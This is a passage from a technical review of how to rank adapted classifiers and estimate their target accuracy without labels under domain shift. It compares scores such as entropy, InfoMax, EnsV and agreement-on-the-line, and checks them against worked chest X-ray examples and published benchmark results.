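Weill and Wang compared pseudo-labels with importance weighting on a dataset of 900 raisins of two varieties. They split the data so that covariate shift held by design. The average log-loss (a penalty for assigning a low probability to the true class) was 0.502 with source validation, 0.478 and 0.469 with two versions of importance weighting, 0.428 with pseudo-labels and 0.373 with the oracle.

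They also used pseudo-labels to decide when to stop training a large pretrained network on the Camelyon17 tumour data. They trained it on data from three hospitals and used a fourth as the target. The target log-loss, averaged over three training runs, was 2.09 with source validation, 0.82 with pseudo-labels and 0.43 with the oracle.

That is a large improvement in a setting that, as the paper acknowledges, probably violates the covariate shift assumption. But it comes from only three runs and one target hospital. The oracle stopped training after 1, 5 and 2 passes through the data, the pseudo-labels after 1, 2 and 13, and source validation after 8, 18 and 21. A simple rule of stopping very early might have done as well as the pseudo-labels.

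## Ranking candidate models by their predictions on unlabelled target data

Every method in the previous section needs labelled source data. If only the trained models and the target inputs are available, as in source-free adaptation, developers can still compare the candidates' predictions. A candidate that sorts $n$ target inputs into $C$ classes produces an $n\times C$ table $P$ of probabilities, whose row $p_i$ holds its prediction for input $i$. Developers can compute a single score from each candidate's table and keep the candidate with the best score. Each scoring method relies on an assumption about what an accurate model's predictions look like.

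### Entropy and InfoMax

The simplest assumption is that an accurate model is sure of its answers. The entropy of a prediction,

$$H(p)=-\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_c\log p_c,$$

measures how spread out its probabilities are. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when all classes are equally likely. Developers average it over the target inputs and choose the candidate with the lowest mean. The idea is that inputs of the same class form clusters, and a good decision boundary runs through the sparse regions between clusters, so few inputs lie close to it.

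Suppose the task is to classify 300 X-rays as healthy lungs, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia, with 100 of each. A varied model assigns 100 images to each class, giving the chosen class a probability of 90% and the other two 5% each. A collapsed model labels every image healthy with 99% confidence. The varied model's mean entropy is 0.39. The collapsed model's is 0.06, and would be zero, the best possible score, if it were 100% confident. The entropy rule therefore chooses the collapsed model, which is right a third of the time.

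InfoMax repairs this by adding a diversity term. It estimates the mutual information between inputs and predictions, or how much the input tells us about the predicted class:

$$\text{InfoMax}=H(\bar p)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i),\qquad \bar p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i.$$

A higher score is better. The first term is large when the model uses all the classes about equally. The varied model scores $1.10-0.39\approx0.70$, calculated from the unrounded terms. The collapsed model scores zero because its average prediction is the same as each individual prediction.

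The diversity term causes errors when the target classes really are unbalanced. Suppose 270 of the 300 patients are healthy and 15 have each kind of pneumonia. A skewed model that classifies every patient correctly with 90% confidence scores only 0.21. The varied model still scores 0.70, although it labels only 100 patients healthy and so can classify at most 130 of the 300 correctly.

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, found this problem in photographs from wildlife cameras, where some species are much more common than others. Across 66 models, the rank correlation with performance was −0.19 for InfoMax and 0.85 for plain entropy.

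### Scores from the whole prediction table

The nuclear norm of $P$, written $\|P\|_*$, is the sum of its singular values. These measure how far the rows of the table extend in different directions. A confident row is longer than an uncertain one, and rows that favour different classes point in different directions, so the sum rewards both confidence and variety. Deng and colleagues scale it to

$$\frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{n\min(n,C)}},$$

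which is 1 for a model that is certain of every answer and uses all classes equally. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, proposed it as a selection score after other researchers had used it as a training objective. Higher should be better. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) describes choosing the minimum instead, which would favour the collapsed model.

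Class correlation uses the $C\times C$ matrix $K=P^\top P$. Its off-diagonal entries grow when the model hesitates between two classes, and its diagonal entries are equal when the model uses all classes equally. The score is the cosine similarity between $K$ and the identity matrix,

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K)}{\sqrt C\,\|K\|_F},$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 for certain, balanced predictions. It falls to $1/\sqrt C$ both when the model collapses and when it gives every class the same probability.

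Deng and colleagues replace the identity matrix with a diagonal matrix of expected class frequencies, which they estimate using a large vision-language model. In the unbalanced example, the true frequencies would give the skewed model 0.99 and the varied model 0.63, so the rule would choose correctly. This works only if the developers can estimate those frequencies.

Soft neighbourhood density assumes that an accurate model places each input close to many others. It computes the similarity of every pair of predictions and turns each row of similarities into probabilities:

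$$S=\operatorname{softmax}(PP^\top/\tau),\qquad \text{SND}=-\frac1n\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\log S_{ij}.$$

The small constant $\tau$ makes near neighbours count much more than distant ones. Some versions use the network's internal features instead of its predictions. A higher score is supposed to indicate a better model, but Musgrave and colleagues point out that a model that puts all inputs in one cluster gets the maximum score.

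| Score | Better | Varied model (100, 100, 100) | Collapsed model (300, 0, 0) | Skewed model (270, 15, 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | Lower | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| InfoMax | Higher | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Nuclear norm | Higher | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Class correlation | Higher | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | Higher | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

MixVal, introduced in *Mixed Samples as Probes for Unsupervised Model Selection in Domain Adaptation*, blends two target images into $\tilde x=a\,x_i+(1-a)\,x_j$, with $a$ above one half, and checks whether the model gives the blend the label it gave to the dominant image $x_i$. Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) explain in *SKADA-Bench* that blends within a predicted class test whether its members lie close together, and blends across classes test whether the boundary runs through a crowded region. A collapsed model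 passes every check because it gives all images the same label.

Swapping two classes throughout a model's predictions, such as "healthy" and "bacterial pneumonia", would not change any of these scores except class correlation with unequal expected frequencies. The other scores therefore cannot reveal that an adaptation algorithm has matched one hospital's sick patients with the other's healthy ones.

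### Agreement with the average candidate

Instead of scoring each candidate separately, developers can compare the candidates with each other. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, propose a rule called EnsV. It averages the predictions of all $m$ candidates,

$$q(x)=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}f_k(x),$$

takes the most probable class under $q$ as the label of each target input, and chooses the candidate that agrees with these labels most often. It needs no source data or further training. Where models return only final labels, developers can take a vote instead. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* used two collections of predictions of this kind, and EnsV was the only one of five existing rules it could apply to them.

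The paper proves a proposition about log loss. For an input $x$ whose true class is $y$,

$$-\log q_y(x)\;<\;\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}-\log f_{k,y}(x)\;<\;\max_k\big(-\log f_{k,y}(x)\big).$$

The first inequality holds because $-\log$ is convex, so its value at an average is below the average of its values (Jensen's inequality). The second holds because an average is below its largest term. Both become equalities if all the candidates give the true class the same probability. Averaged over the target, the ensemble's log loss is therefore lower than the worst candidate's.

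Hu and colleagues' proposition doesn't support their conclusion that EnsV is theoretically certified to avoid choosing the worst candidate. The proposition is about the average of the candidates' predictions, but EnsV selects the candidate closest to that average, and several similar poor models can pull the average towards their own predictions.

Suppose five candidate models sort 100 images into two classes, and each always gives 90% probability to the class it chooses. Four are near copies. One of these is wrong on 40 images, and the other three make the same mistakes, except that each gets a different two of the 40 right. The fifth model is wrong on only ten images, none among the 40.

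At least three of the five candidates are wrong on each of the 40 images, so the average is wrong too. The four copies outvote the fifth candidate on its ten mistakes. The average is therefore right on 60 images.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Agreement with the average |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | 60% | 100% |
| Each of the other three copies | 62% | 98% |
| Fifth candidate | 90% | 50% |

EnsV picks the first copy, which is the worst model in the pool. The proposition still holds, since the average has a log loss of 0.59 and the first copy has 0.98.

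Hu and colleagues list pools made up mostly of poor models among EnsV's limitations. They tested for this problem with 28 candidates trained by one algorithm, starting with the best candidate alone and adding worse and worse ones. EnsV's choice stayed above the pool's median accuracy, which is encouraging, although the test covered only one pool.

They also warn about pools with one good and one poor model, because in two-class problems EnsV would choose between the two entirely by confidence. If the second hospital applied EnsV to classifiers A and B alone, the average would match the more confident classifier's prediction on each of the 200 X-rays where A and B disagree. EnsV would therefore choose A if A were the more confident on more than 100 of them.

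### How often each rule chose the worst model

Hu and colleagues compared EnsV with eight existing rules, using 12 adaptation methods and five benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks (Office-31, Office-Home, VisDA and DomainNet-126) involve classifying images. The fifth involves labelling every pixel of a street scene after training on scenes from a video game. For most tasks they varied one hyperparameter of one method, usually over seven values, and counted how often each rule picked the worst of the resulting models.

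The source and target have the same classes in closed-set tasks, while the target lacks some of the source's classes in partial-set tasks. Only EnsV and the four rules that use target predictions applied to the source-free tasks.

| Rule | Closed-set | Partial-set | Source-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 16 of 110 | 2 of 24 | – |
| Importance weighting | 15 of 110 | 3 of 24 | – |
| Deep embedded validation | 9 of 110 | 1 of 24 | – |
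| Reverse validation | 2 of 110 | 1 of 24 | – |
| Entropy | 15 of 131 | 7 of 24 | 16 of 17 |
| InfoMax | 9 of 131 | 12 of 24 | 16 of 17 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 33 of 131 | 3 of 24 | 11 of 17 |
| Class correlation | 80 of 131 | 4 of 24 | 3 of 17 |
| EnsV | 0 of 131 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 17 |

Choosing at random among seven candidates would pick the worst one about 19 times in 131. Choosing by entropy picked it 15 times, which is only slightly better than chance, and choosing by soft neighbourhood density picked it 33 times, which is clearly worse.

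Class correlation's 80 probably comes from choosing models with the lowest score, when higher is better. The paper's appendix gives the formula without the factor $\sqrt C$ and lists lower values as better. But for three classes, that version is about 1.7 for confident, balanced predictions and 1 for a collapsed model, so choosing the lowest value favours collapse. Deng and colleagues, who treat higher values as better, found class correlation to be one of the best scores.

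The partial-set results fit the explanation of the diversity term. InfoMax picked the worst model less often than entropy when both domains had the same classes, but more often when the target lacked some classes.

The source-free failures probably have another cause. Most of these tasks used SHOT, an adaptation method that trains a model to increase almost the same quantity that InfoMax measures. A hyperparameter value that lets this objective dominate training can improve the score without improving accuracy. On Office-Home, selecting SHOT models by either entropy or InfoMax gave an average accuracy of 67.2%, the lowest available, while selecting by EnsV gave 71.9%, close to the best available average of 72.1%.

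On closed-set Office-Home tasks, EnsV's choices averaged 70.36% accuracy across six adaptation methods. The best possible choices averaged 70.72% and the worst 60.26%. Source validation averaged 66.26%, and reverse validation, the best of the existing rules, averaged 69.68%.

EnsV also did well where the source and target each had classes that the other lacked. On a measure that combines accuracy on shared classes with detection of unknown ones, the models it selected averaged 69.0, compared with 73.0 for the best possible choices and 34.3 for those selected by entropy. But for one method on VisDA, EnsV selected a model with 73.4% accuracy, while soft neighbourhood density selected one with 77.4%. When Hu and colleagues varied two hyperparameters on Office-Home, giving 28 candidates, EnsV beat entropy by only 0.13 points.

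These results are good evidence that EnsV is reliable for tuning a single method over a sensible range of settings. In most cases, most of the candidate models then work reasonably well, so the average of their predictions is a good guide for ranking them. The experiments provide less evidence about pools that mix many algorithms or include many failed training runs.

### Why the comparisons disagree

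Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, tested 15 scores on 21 image transfers with six adaptation algorithms. They used separate target images for training, selection and testing. Their ranking is quite different from Hu and colleagues'. The table shows the target accuracy of the selected models in percent.

| Rule | Hu and colleagues, Office-Home | Ericsson and colleagues, 21 transfers |
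|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 66.26 | 65.55 |
| InfoMax | 68.84 | 64.53 |
| Nuclear norm | not tested | 64.32 |
| Entropy | 68.63 | 62.14 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 66.02 | 34.54 |
| Oracle | 70.72 | 69.87 |

Much of the difference probably comes from the candidate models. Ericsson and colleagues drew a new learning rate for every run and saved 20 checkpoints from each, which likely produced some broken models. Source validation easily rules out a network that can no longer classify even source images, but soft neighbourhood density may rank it highly. Hu and colleagues mostly varied the strength of one adaptation term and kept only the final checkpoint, so fewer candidates were broken and the task was mainly to choose how much to adapt.

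Source validation, which selects models by their accuracy on labelled source data, is a poor way to find the model that will do best on the target data. For CDAN, a method that trains features to confuse a domain classifier, selecting models this way gave an average target accuracy of 59.0% on Office-Home, only about two points above the worst possible selection. Models that adapted weakly probably kept higher source accuracy, so source validation favoured them.

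Musgrave and colleagues trained ten adaptation algorithms on 31 image transfers with 100 random settings each, at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, and scored a million checkpoints. Source validation was the best selection rule for six of the ten algorithms. But on DomainNet-126, it ranked most checkpoints correctly while placing the unadapted model first. When they used source validation to tune the adversarial method DANN, its accuracy on the 12 DomainNet transfers never exceeded that of the unadapted model. On a transfer from plain to modified handwritten digits, source validation selected models with 57.6% accuracy, although models with 92.2% accuracy were available.

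A rule's scores can correlate strongly with accuracy even when its top choice is bad, which makes the rule useless for selecting a model. Musgrave and colleagues therefore use a weighted rank correlation, which gives more weight to checkpoints with a high score or high accuracy. In one Office-Home transfer, entropy's ordinary rank correlation with accuracy was 0.85, but its weighted correlation was 0.25. Models with accuracies from 40% to 70% all had roughly the same entropy.

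The ClassAMI score did well in both studies. It groups the model's internal features into clusters and measures how well the clusters match the predicted labels, beyond chance. A fully collapsed model scores about zero. In Ericsson and colleagues' study, selecting models by ClassAMI gave 66.29% accuracy, the highest of the 15 scores. In Musgrave and colleagues' study, it was the best rule for three algorithms, including the most accurate one. Soft neighbourhood density came last in Musgrave and colleagues' comparison and second to last in Ericsson and colleagues'.

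Lalou and colleagues used 51 shifts in images, text, tables and recordings of brain activity to test 20 methods that don't train deep networks. The correlation between each score and target accuracy was 0.71 for circular validation (a form of reverse validation), 0.56 for importance weighting and 0.34 for MixVal. It was at most 0.06 for entropy, soft neighbourhood density and deep embedded validation.

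Those correlations are partly unfair to entropy because they pool all the datasets. A mean entropy of 0.6 is close to the maximum for two classes (0.69) but far below the maximum for 65 (4.17), whereas importance weighting and circular validation produce accuracies, which have the same scale on every dataset. A developer choosing a model for one target doesn't need a score that is comparable across datasets. Circular validation also did well when used to select models, and was the best rule for 10 of the 20 methods. Hu and colleagues' results for reverse validation are consistent with this.

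Even the best rules' scores correlated only loosely with accuracy. Models that scored close to 1 under circular validation had accuracies anywhere from 50% to 100%. Lalou and colleagues left circular validation out of their tests of deep networks because it requires training each network twice. In those tests, MixVal was the best rule for four of seven methods.

Deng and colleagues report the most favourable results for scores based on predictions. They ranked finished models, including 180 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet and 90 vision-language models, on unlabelled test sets. The average rank correlation with performance was 0.88 for the nuclear norm, 0.85 for class correlation, 0.68 for InfoMax and 0.58 for entropy. On the Camelyon17 tumour data, where source accuracy predicts target accuracy poorly, the nuclear norm still reached 0.77, while entropy reached only 0.17.

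Ericsson and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.35 for the nuclear norm. One possible reason is that they tested models adapted to the unlabelled target, which can learn to make confident and varied predictions there without being right, while none of Deng and colleagues' models had trained on it. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the nuclear norm should then do worst with BNM, the algorithm that trains models to maximise it. Its choices fell 4.2 points short of the oracle for BNM and 5.6 points short for DANN, which doesn't maximise it. Deng and colleagues' models also came from many architectures and training schemes, and large differences in quality are easier to rank.

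Class imbalance also affects the nuclear norm. Deng and colleagues made some classes rarer in corrupted ImageNet test sets and used the scores to estimate how one model's accuracy changed from one test set to another. The nuclear norm, class correlation and InfoMax became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one. Average confidence, which has no diversity term, remained reliable. Data from a hospital where pneumonia is rare could easily fall below that 40% ratio.

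### Choosing the algorithm as well

Developers also have to choose between algorithms, and a score that ranks one algorithm's checkpoints well may fail to rank checkpoints from several. In the August 2026 study of more than 80,000 medical-imaging models, Xiong and colleagues tested source validation on a brain-scan transfer. Its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.57 among the checkpoints of one algorithm, but −0.04 when they pooled the ten checkpoints it scored highest from each algorithm.

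When the candidate models all came from a single algorithm, the results depended on the algorithm. On a transfer between two types of eye scan, the nuclear norm had a correlation of 0.88 for one algorithm and −0.42 for another. ClassAMI's correlation for the same algorithm was 0.53 on one transfer and −0.51 on another. A developer can't tell from the scores whether the correlation is positive or negative.

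In July 2026, Xiong and colleagues proposed an agreement-based method for choosing the algorithm and its hyperparameters together. It uses 13 existing validators, including entropy, InfoMax, the nuclear norm, class correlation, soft neighbourhood density, MixVal and ClassAMI. The method takes each validator's top-ranked checkpoint from each algorithm, so no algorithm can dominate just because many of its checkpoints score well. It averages these checkpoints' predictions and labels each target image with the most probable class. It then picks the candidate from the whole pool that agrees most with these labels. It calculates agreement separately for each class and averages the results, so common classes don't outweigh rare ones.

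The method was tested on seven brain-scan and chest X-ray transfers. The table gives the accuracy of the selected models, averaged over classes and transfers.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single validator | 81.5% |
| Nominations from one pool, ignoring which algorithm each checkpoint came from | 81.7% |
| Average of all checkpoints, with no nominations | 83.0% |
| Nominations within each algorithm | 84.5% |
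| Oracle | 90.8% |

Averaging all checkpoints, a rule close to EnsV, accounts for half of the three-point gain over the best single validator. Nominating from one pool did worse than using no nominations. Xiong and colleagues suggest that each validator then gives higher scores to algorithms whose training objective resembles its own formula, which makes the nominated models less diverse.

The method still falls 6.4 points short of the oracle (before rounding), and it requires a lot of computing time. One training run on brain scans takes 6 to 15 hours, so training nine algorithms with three settings each takes about 160 to 400 hours for one split of the data.

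Bad models can still outnumber good ones among the nominated checkpoints. In the August study, the group averaged the nominated checkpoints' predictions and used the average as the classifier. Its accuracy over eleven transfers was 78.0%, almost the same as the 78.2% from picking the best validator for each transfer in hindsight. But on one transfer between chest X-ray collections, the average was right only 55.1% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the best validator's choice reached 74.9% and the oracle's 82.9%. Xiong and colleagues attribute such failures to poor checkpoints in the average. A rule that picks the candidate closest to the averaged predictions would have been matching predictions that were wrong almost half the time. The July study did not test this transfer, since its seven transfers included the same two collections only in the opposite direction.

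## Estimating target accuracy without labels

The best candidate may still not be accurate enough to use. Suppose the second hospital will use a pneumonia classifier only if it is right on at least 88% of X-rays. Even if classifier A is better than B, the hospital needs an estimate of A's accuracy on its own patients. If that estimate is too high, the hospital could deploy a classifier it should have rejected.

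No estimator works under every shift, so each relies on some regularity that held in earlier tests. Researchers usually judge estimators by their mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points.

### Average thresholded confidence

The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, where confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen class. If the model is calibrated, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, its average confidence equals its accuracy. But a model calibrated on source data may not stay calibrated after a shift. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes that average confidence can then overestimate a detector's accuracy.

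A common correction, called difference of confidences, subtracts the drop in average confidence from source to target from the source accuracy. It did very well under covariate shift in the experiments in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025).

Average thresholded confidence, the method of Garg and colleagues, counts predictions instead of averaging confidence. It gives each input a score $s(x)$, either the model's confidence or its negative entropy, and finds the threshold $t$ at which the share of held-out source examples below $t$ equals the source error. The share of target inputs below the same threshold is then the estimated target error:

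$$p_S(s(x)<t)=R_S(f),\qquad \widehat R_T(f)=p_T(s(x)<t).$$

Classifier A is wrong on 80 of 1,000 held-out images from the first hospital. Suppose its confidence is below 71% on exactly 80 of those images, so the threshold is 71%. If its confidence is below 71% on 150 of the second hospital's 1,000 X-rays, its estimated accuracy there is 85%, and that hospital should not deploy it.

The threshold doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Some predictions below it are right and some above it are wrong, and the estimate is correct only if these two groups are the same size:

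$$\widehat R_T(f)-R_T(f)=p_T(\text{right, below }t)-p_T(\text{wrong, above }t).$$

The choice of threshold makes the two groups equal in size on the source data, but their sizes may differ on the target data. The table shows how the 1,000 images might divide.

| | Wrong, below 71% | Right, below 71% | Wrong, above 71% | Right, above 71% | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
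| First hospital | 50 | 30 | 30 | 890 | 92% | 92% |
| Second hospital, blurrier images | 90 | 60 | 60 | 790 | 85% | 85% |
| Second hospital, confident errors | 40 | 20 | 180 | 760 | 94% | 78% |

In the last row, A relies on the metal token, but the second hospital uses tokens differently, and most of its pneumonia cases are early ones with faint signs in the lungs. These signs do little to lower A's confidence when the token misleads it. The hospital would expect 94% accuracy but get 78%.

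A's and B's errors must add up to at least 20%, which can sometimes expose such a mistake. If the method estimates A's error at 6% and B's at below 14%, at least one estimate is wrong.

Garg and colleagues prove that the method is accurate under one kind of spurious correlation. In their example, one feature fully determines the label, and a second, spurious feature matches the label less often in the target than in the source. A linear classifier that uses both features makes errors only where the spurious feature disagrees with the label, and its least confident predictions are on the same inputs. If such inputs become twice as common, both the errors and the predictions below the threshold double, so the estimate stays correct. The proof requires the reliable feature to have the same distribution within each class in the source and target. If the target lacks that feature's clearest values,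 as when patients show only the faint signs of early pneumonia, the method can overestimate accuracy.

In their experiments, they first calibrated the models with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant chosen on source data. On re-collected ImageNet photographs, the version that uses entropy had a mean absolute error of 0.8 points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. The entropy version did much worse when the target contained new varieties of the same classes, such as animal breeds missing from training. On Nonliving-26, one such dataset of man-made objects, its error was 10.3 points for familiar varieties and 18.3 for new ones, though it was still the best method tested there.

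Later tests show a similar range. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that average thresholded confidence had an error of 2.9 points on one group of shifts and 35.6 on another. Using a separate threshold for each class lowered the larger error to 27.4 points but raised the smaller one to 3.6. An average error of about two points on standard benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the estimate will be accurate at a new hospital.

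### Agreement-on-the-line

When source and target accuracy follow a line across models, a developer who knows the line can use it to estimate each model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* offers a way to estimate the line without target labels. It uses the agreement of two models, which is the share of inputs to which they give the same label and can be measured without true labels. Across many pairs of neural networks, target agreement followed a line when plotted against source agreement, and this line had almost the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy.

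The method uses the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, as for accuracy. It measures the agreement of every pair of models in both domains and finds the slope $a$ and intercept $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_T(f_i,f_j))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_S(f_i,f_j))-b\Big)^2.$$

The simple version of the method, ALine-S, then puts each model's source accuracy into the fitted line:

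$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_T(f)=\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_S(f))+b\big).$$

Suppose the first hospital kept a dozen networks from its project, and the fitted line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.44. A pair that agrees on 90% of the first hospital's images then agrees on 80% of the second's, as A and B do. A's source accuracy of 92% is 1.41 on the probit scale. Subtracting 0.44 gives 0.97, which corresponds to an estimated target accuracy of 83.3%. The estimate for B is 81.3%, so both are below 88%.

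With a positive slope, ALine-S always ranks the models by source accuracy, so it can show how much accuracy the hospital will lose but can't favour B over A. A second version, ALine-D, also uses each model's own agreements at the target. For every pair, it sets

$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_T(f_i))+\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_T(f_j))\big]=\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_T(f_i,f_j))+a\Big(\tfrac12\big[\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_S(f_i))+\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_S(f_j))\big]-\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_S(f_i,f_j))\Big).$$

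Every term on the right-hand side of the equation can be measured. With at least three models, there are enough equations to solve for every model's target accuracy by least squares. If network A agrees with the other networks less often at the second hospital than the line predicts, its estimated accuracy falls and can drop below B's.

The table shows mean absolute errors, in points, for ALine-D and two alternatives. The method in the last column uses the agreement between models directly as an estimate of their accuracy. $R^2$ measures how closely the agreements follow a line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

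| Target data | $R^2$ of agreement | ALine-D | Average thresholded confidence | Agreement taken as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, re-collected small photographs | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| ImageNetV2, re-collected photographs | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Camelyon17, tumour tissue | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

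The method assumes that plotting models' target accuracy against their source accuracy gives a line. This assumption fails on Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs, where agreement didn't follow a line either. Developers can therefore plot the agreements first and distrust the estimates if the points scatter. Average thresholded confidence has no such check. It was also less accurate than ALine-D for models that did badly on the target, which are the ones a hospital most needs to identify.

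Even a good fit does not prove that the accuracy estimate is correct. If the second hospital changed only its definition of pneumonia, the models would agree with each other as often as before, but their accuracy would fall. The link between the two lines has also been observed only for neural networks on common benchmarks. For other kinds of model, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour methods, the agreement line had a different slope or intercept from the accuracy line.

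Developers need several networks, but these can be checkpoints saved during a single training run. Accuracy estimates from such checkpoints had errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2.

### Agreement among fine-tuned models

Many developers now start from one large pretrained model and train it only briefly on their own task. Copies made this way may be so alike that they make the same mistakes on the target data. If so, they still agree with each other as their accuracy falls, and the fitted line underestimates the drop.

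*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making the copies differ: starting the last layer from different random weights, shuffling the order of the training data, and training on different random subsets of the data. Only starting the last layer from different random weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the agreement line lay close to the diagonal, where agreement is equal on the source and target.

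The researchers measured errors as a percentage of the true value. For classifiers trained on CLIP's features and tested on corrupted photographs, the average error was 14.6% with random last layers, 37.0% with shuffled data and 35.9% with random subsets. Even 14.6% is a large error. The three methods differed less when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of language models, probably because the copies diverged more during training.

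Combining fine-tuned versions of different language models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, also worked. For a shift between two collections of sentence pairs, the estimation error was 2.1% with ALine-S and 6.3% with average thresholded confidence. On re-collected ImageNet photographs, however, average thresholded confidence had the lower error, at 3.0% compared with 8.4% for ALine-S. These comparisons leave out shifts where the agreements fitted a line poorly. The method was unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

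### The disagreement discrepancy bound

A hospital that wants to avoid a bad deployment may prefer a cautious limit to a best guess. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, provide an upper bound on target error. For a classifier $h$ and any other labelling function $h'$, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

$$\Delta(h,h')=p_T(h\neq h')-p_S(h\neq h').$$

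If $h'$ is the true labelling $y^*$, disagreeing with it means making an error, so $R_T(h)=R_S(h)+\Delta(h,y^*)$. The last term is unknown, so the method replaces it with the largest discrepancy it can find. It searches for it by training a second classifier, the critic, to agree with $h$ on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The critic's labels are a pessimistic guess at the true labels because they are consistent with the source evidence about $h$ but make $h$ wrong as often as possible on the target.

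Critics are linear functions of the classifier's internal features or of its logits, the raw scores it gives each class. Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first is an ordinary classification loss that rewards the critic for matching $h$ on the source. The second penalises the critic on each target input when its score for the class $h$ predicts is higher than its average score for the other classes. Developers train critics from several starting points and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

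With $n_S$ source examples and $n_T$ target inputs held out for the measurement, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R_T(h)\le \widehat R_S(h)+\widehat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}.$$

Suppose the critic for classifier A disagrees with it on 3% of the first hospital's images and 25% of the second's. The discrepancy is 22 points, and adding A's source error of 8% gives 30%. With 1,000 images from each hospital and $\delta=0.01$, the last term adds 10.7 points. A's target error is then at most 40.7%, so its accuracy is at least 59.3%. This lower bound is too low to justify deployment, even if A's true accuracy is 90%. With 10,000 images from each hospital, the last term would shrink to 3.4 points.

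The word "almost" is in the title because the bound depends on the assumption that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. Apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so developers can't check it without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that it is reasonable because the critic is trained specifically to make $h$ fail, while the true labels were not chosen for that purpose. The assumption replaces the unmeasurable term $\lambda$ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. The new bound also applies to one classifier instead of a whole class, so it can be much tighter and can differ between candidates.

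They tested the bound on 11 image datasets, with ordinary training and several adaptation algorithms. They report results for domain-adversarial algorithms such as DANN and CDAN separately. A bound is valid here if the true error doesn't exceed it.

| Method | Valid, other training | Valid, domain-adversarial training | Mean absolute error, other training | Mean absolute error, domain-adversarial training |
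|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound with features | 100% | 100% | 28.1 | 19.2 |
| Bound with logits | 98.9% | 75.0% | 15.0 | 9.4 |
| Bound with logits, without the last term | 75.6% | 41.7% | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 30.0% | 18.3% | 6.7 | 8.4 |

Average thresholded confidence was closer to true accuracy on average for models trained in other ways, but it overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases, by an average of 8.4 points. The overestimates grew as true accuracy fell. The bound with logits was wrong in about 1% of cases, by an average of 0.1 points.

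Domain-adversarial training makes the bound less reliable. A critic that disagrees with the classifier much more on the target than on the source would also help distinguish source inputs from target inputs, and the training removes the features that allow this. It therefore eliminates such critics, but the classifier may still make errors on the target. For example, if adaptation matches one hospital's sick patients with the other's healthy ones, any critic that agrees with the classifier on the source also agrees with it on the target, so the bound would be close to zero even though every target prediction is wrong.

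A badly trained critic also makes the bound too low. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) stresses that the bound's accuracy depends on the range of critics available and the loss used to train them.

### Learning from other models

The methods so far rely on the candidate model or on networks trained for the same task. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also use a general-purpose model such as CLIP. They rescale CLIP's probabilities to resemble the candidate's as closely as possible, then average the two sets of predictions, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident on each image. Finally, they measure how closely the candidate matches this average and apply a threshold chosen on labelled source data.

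The mean error over 18 test settings was 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for the best earlier method. With SigLIP, a similar model, it was 7.32. Outside evidence is useful in principle because the two models may make different mistakes, but here it hardly reduced the mean error. It may help even less with X-rays, because a general-purpose model may have learned little about them.

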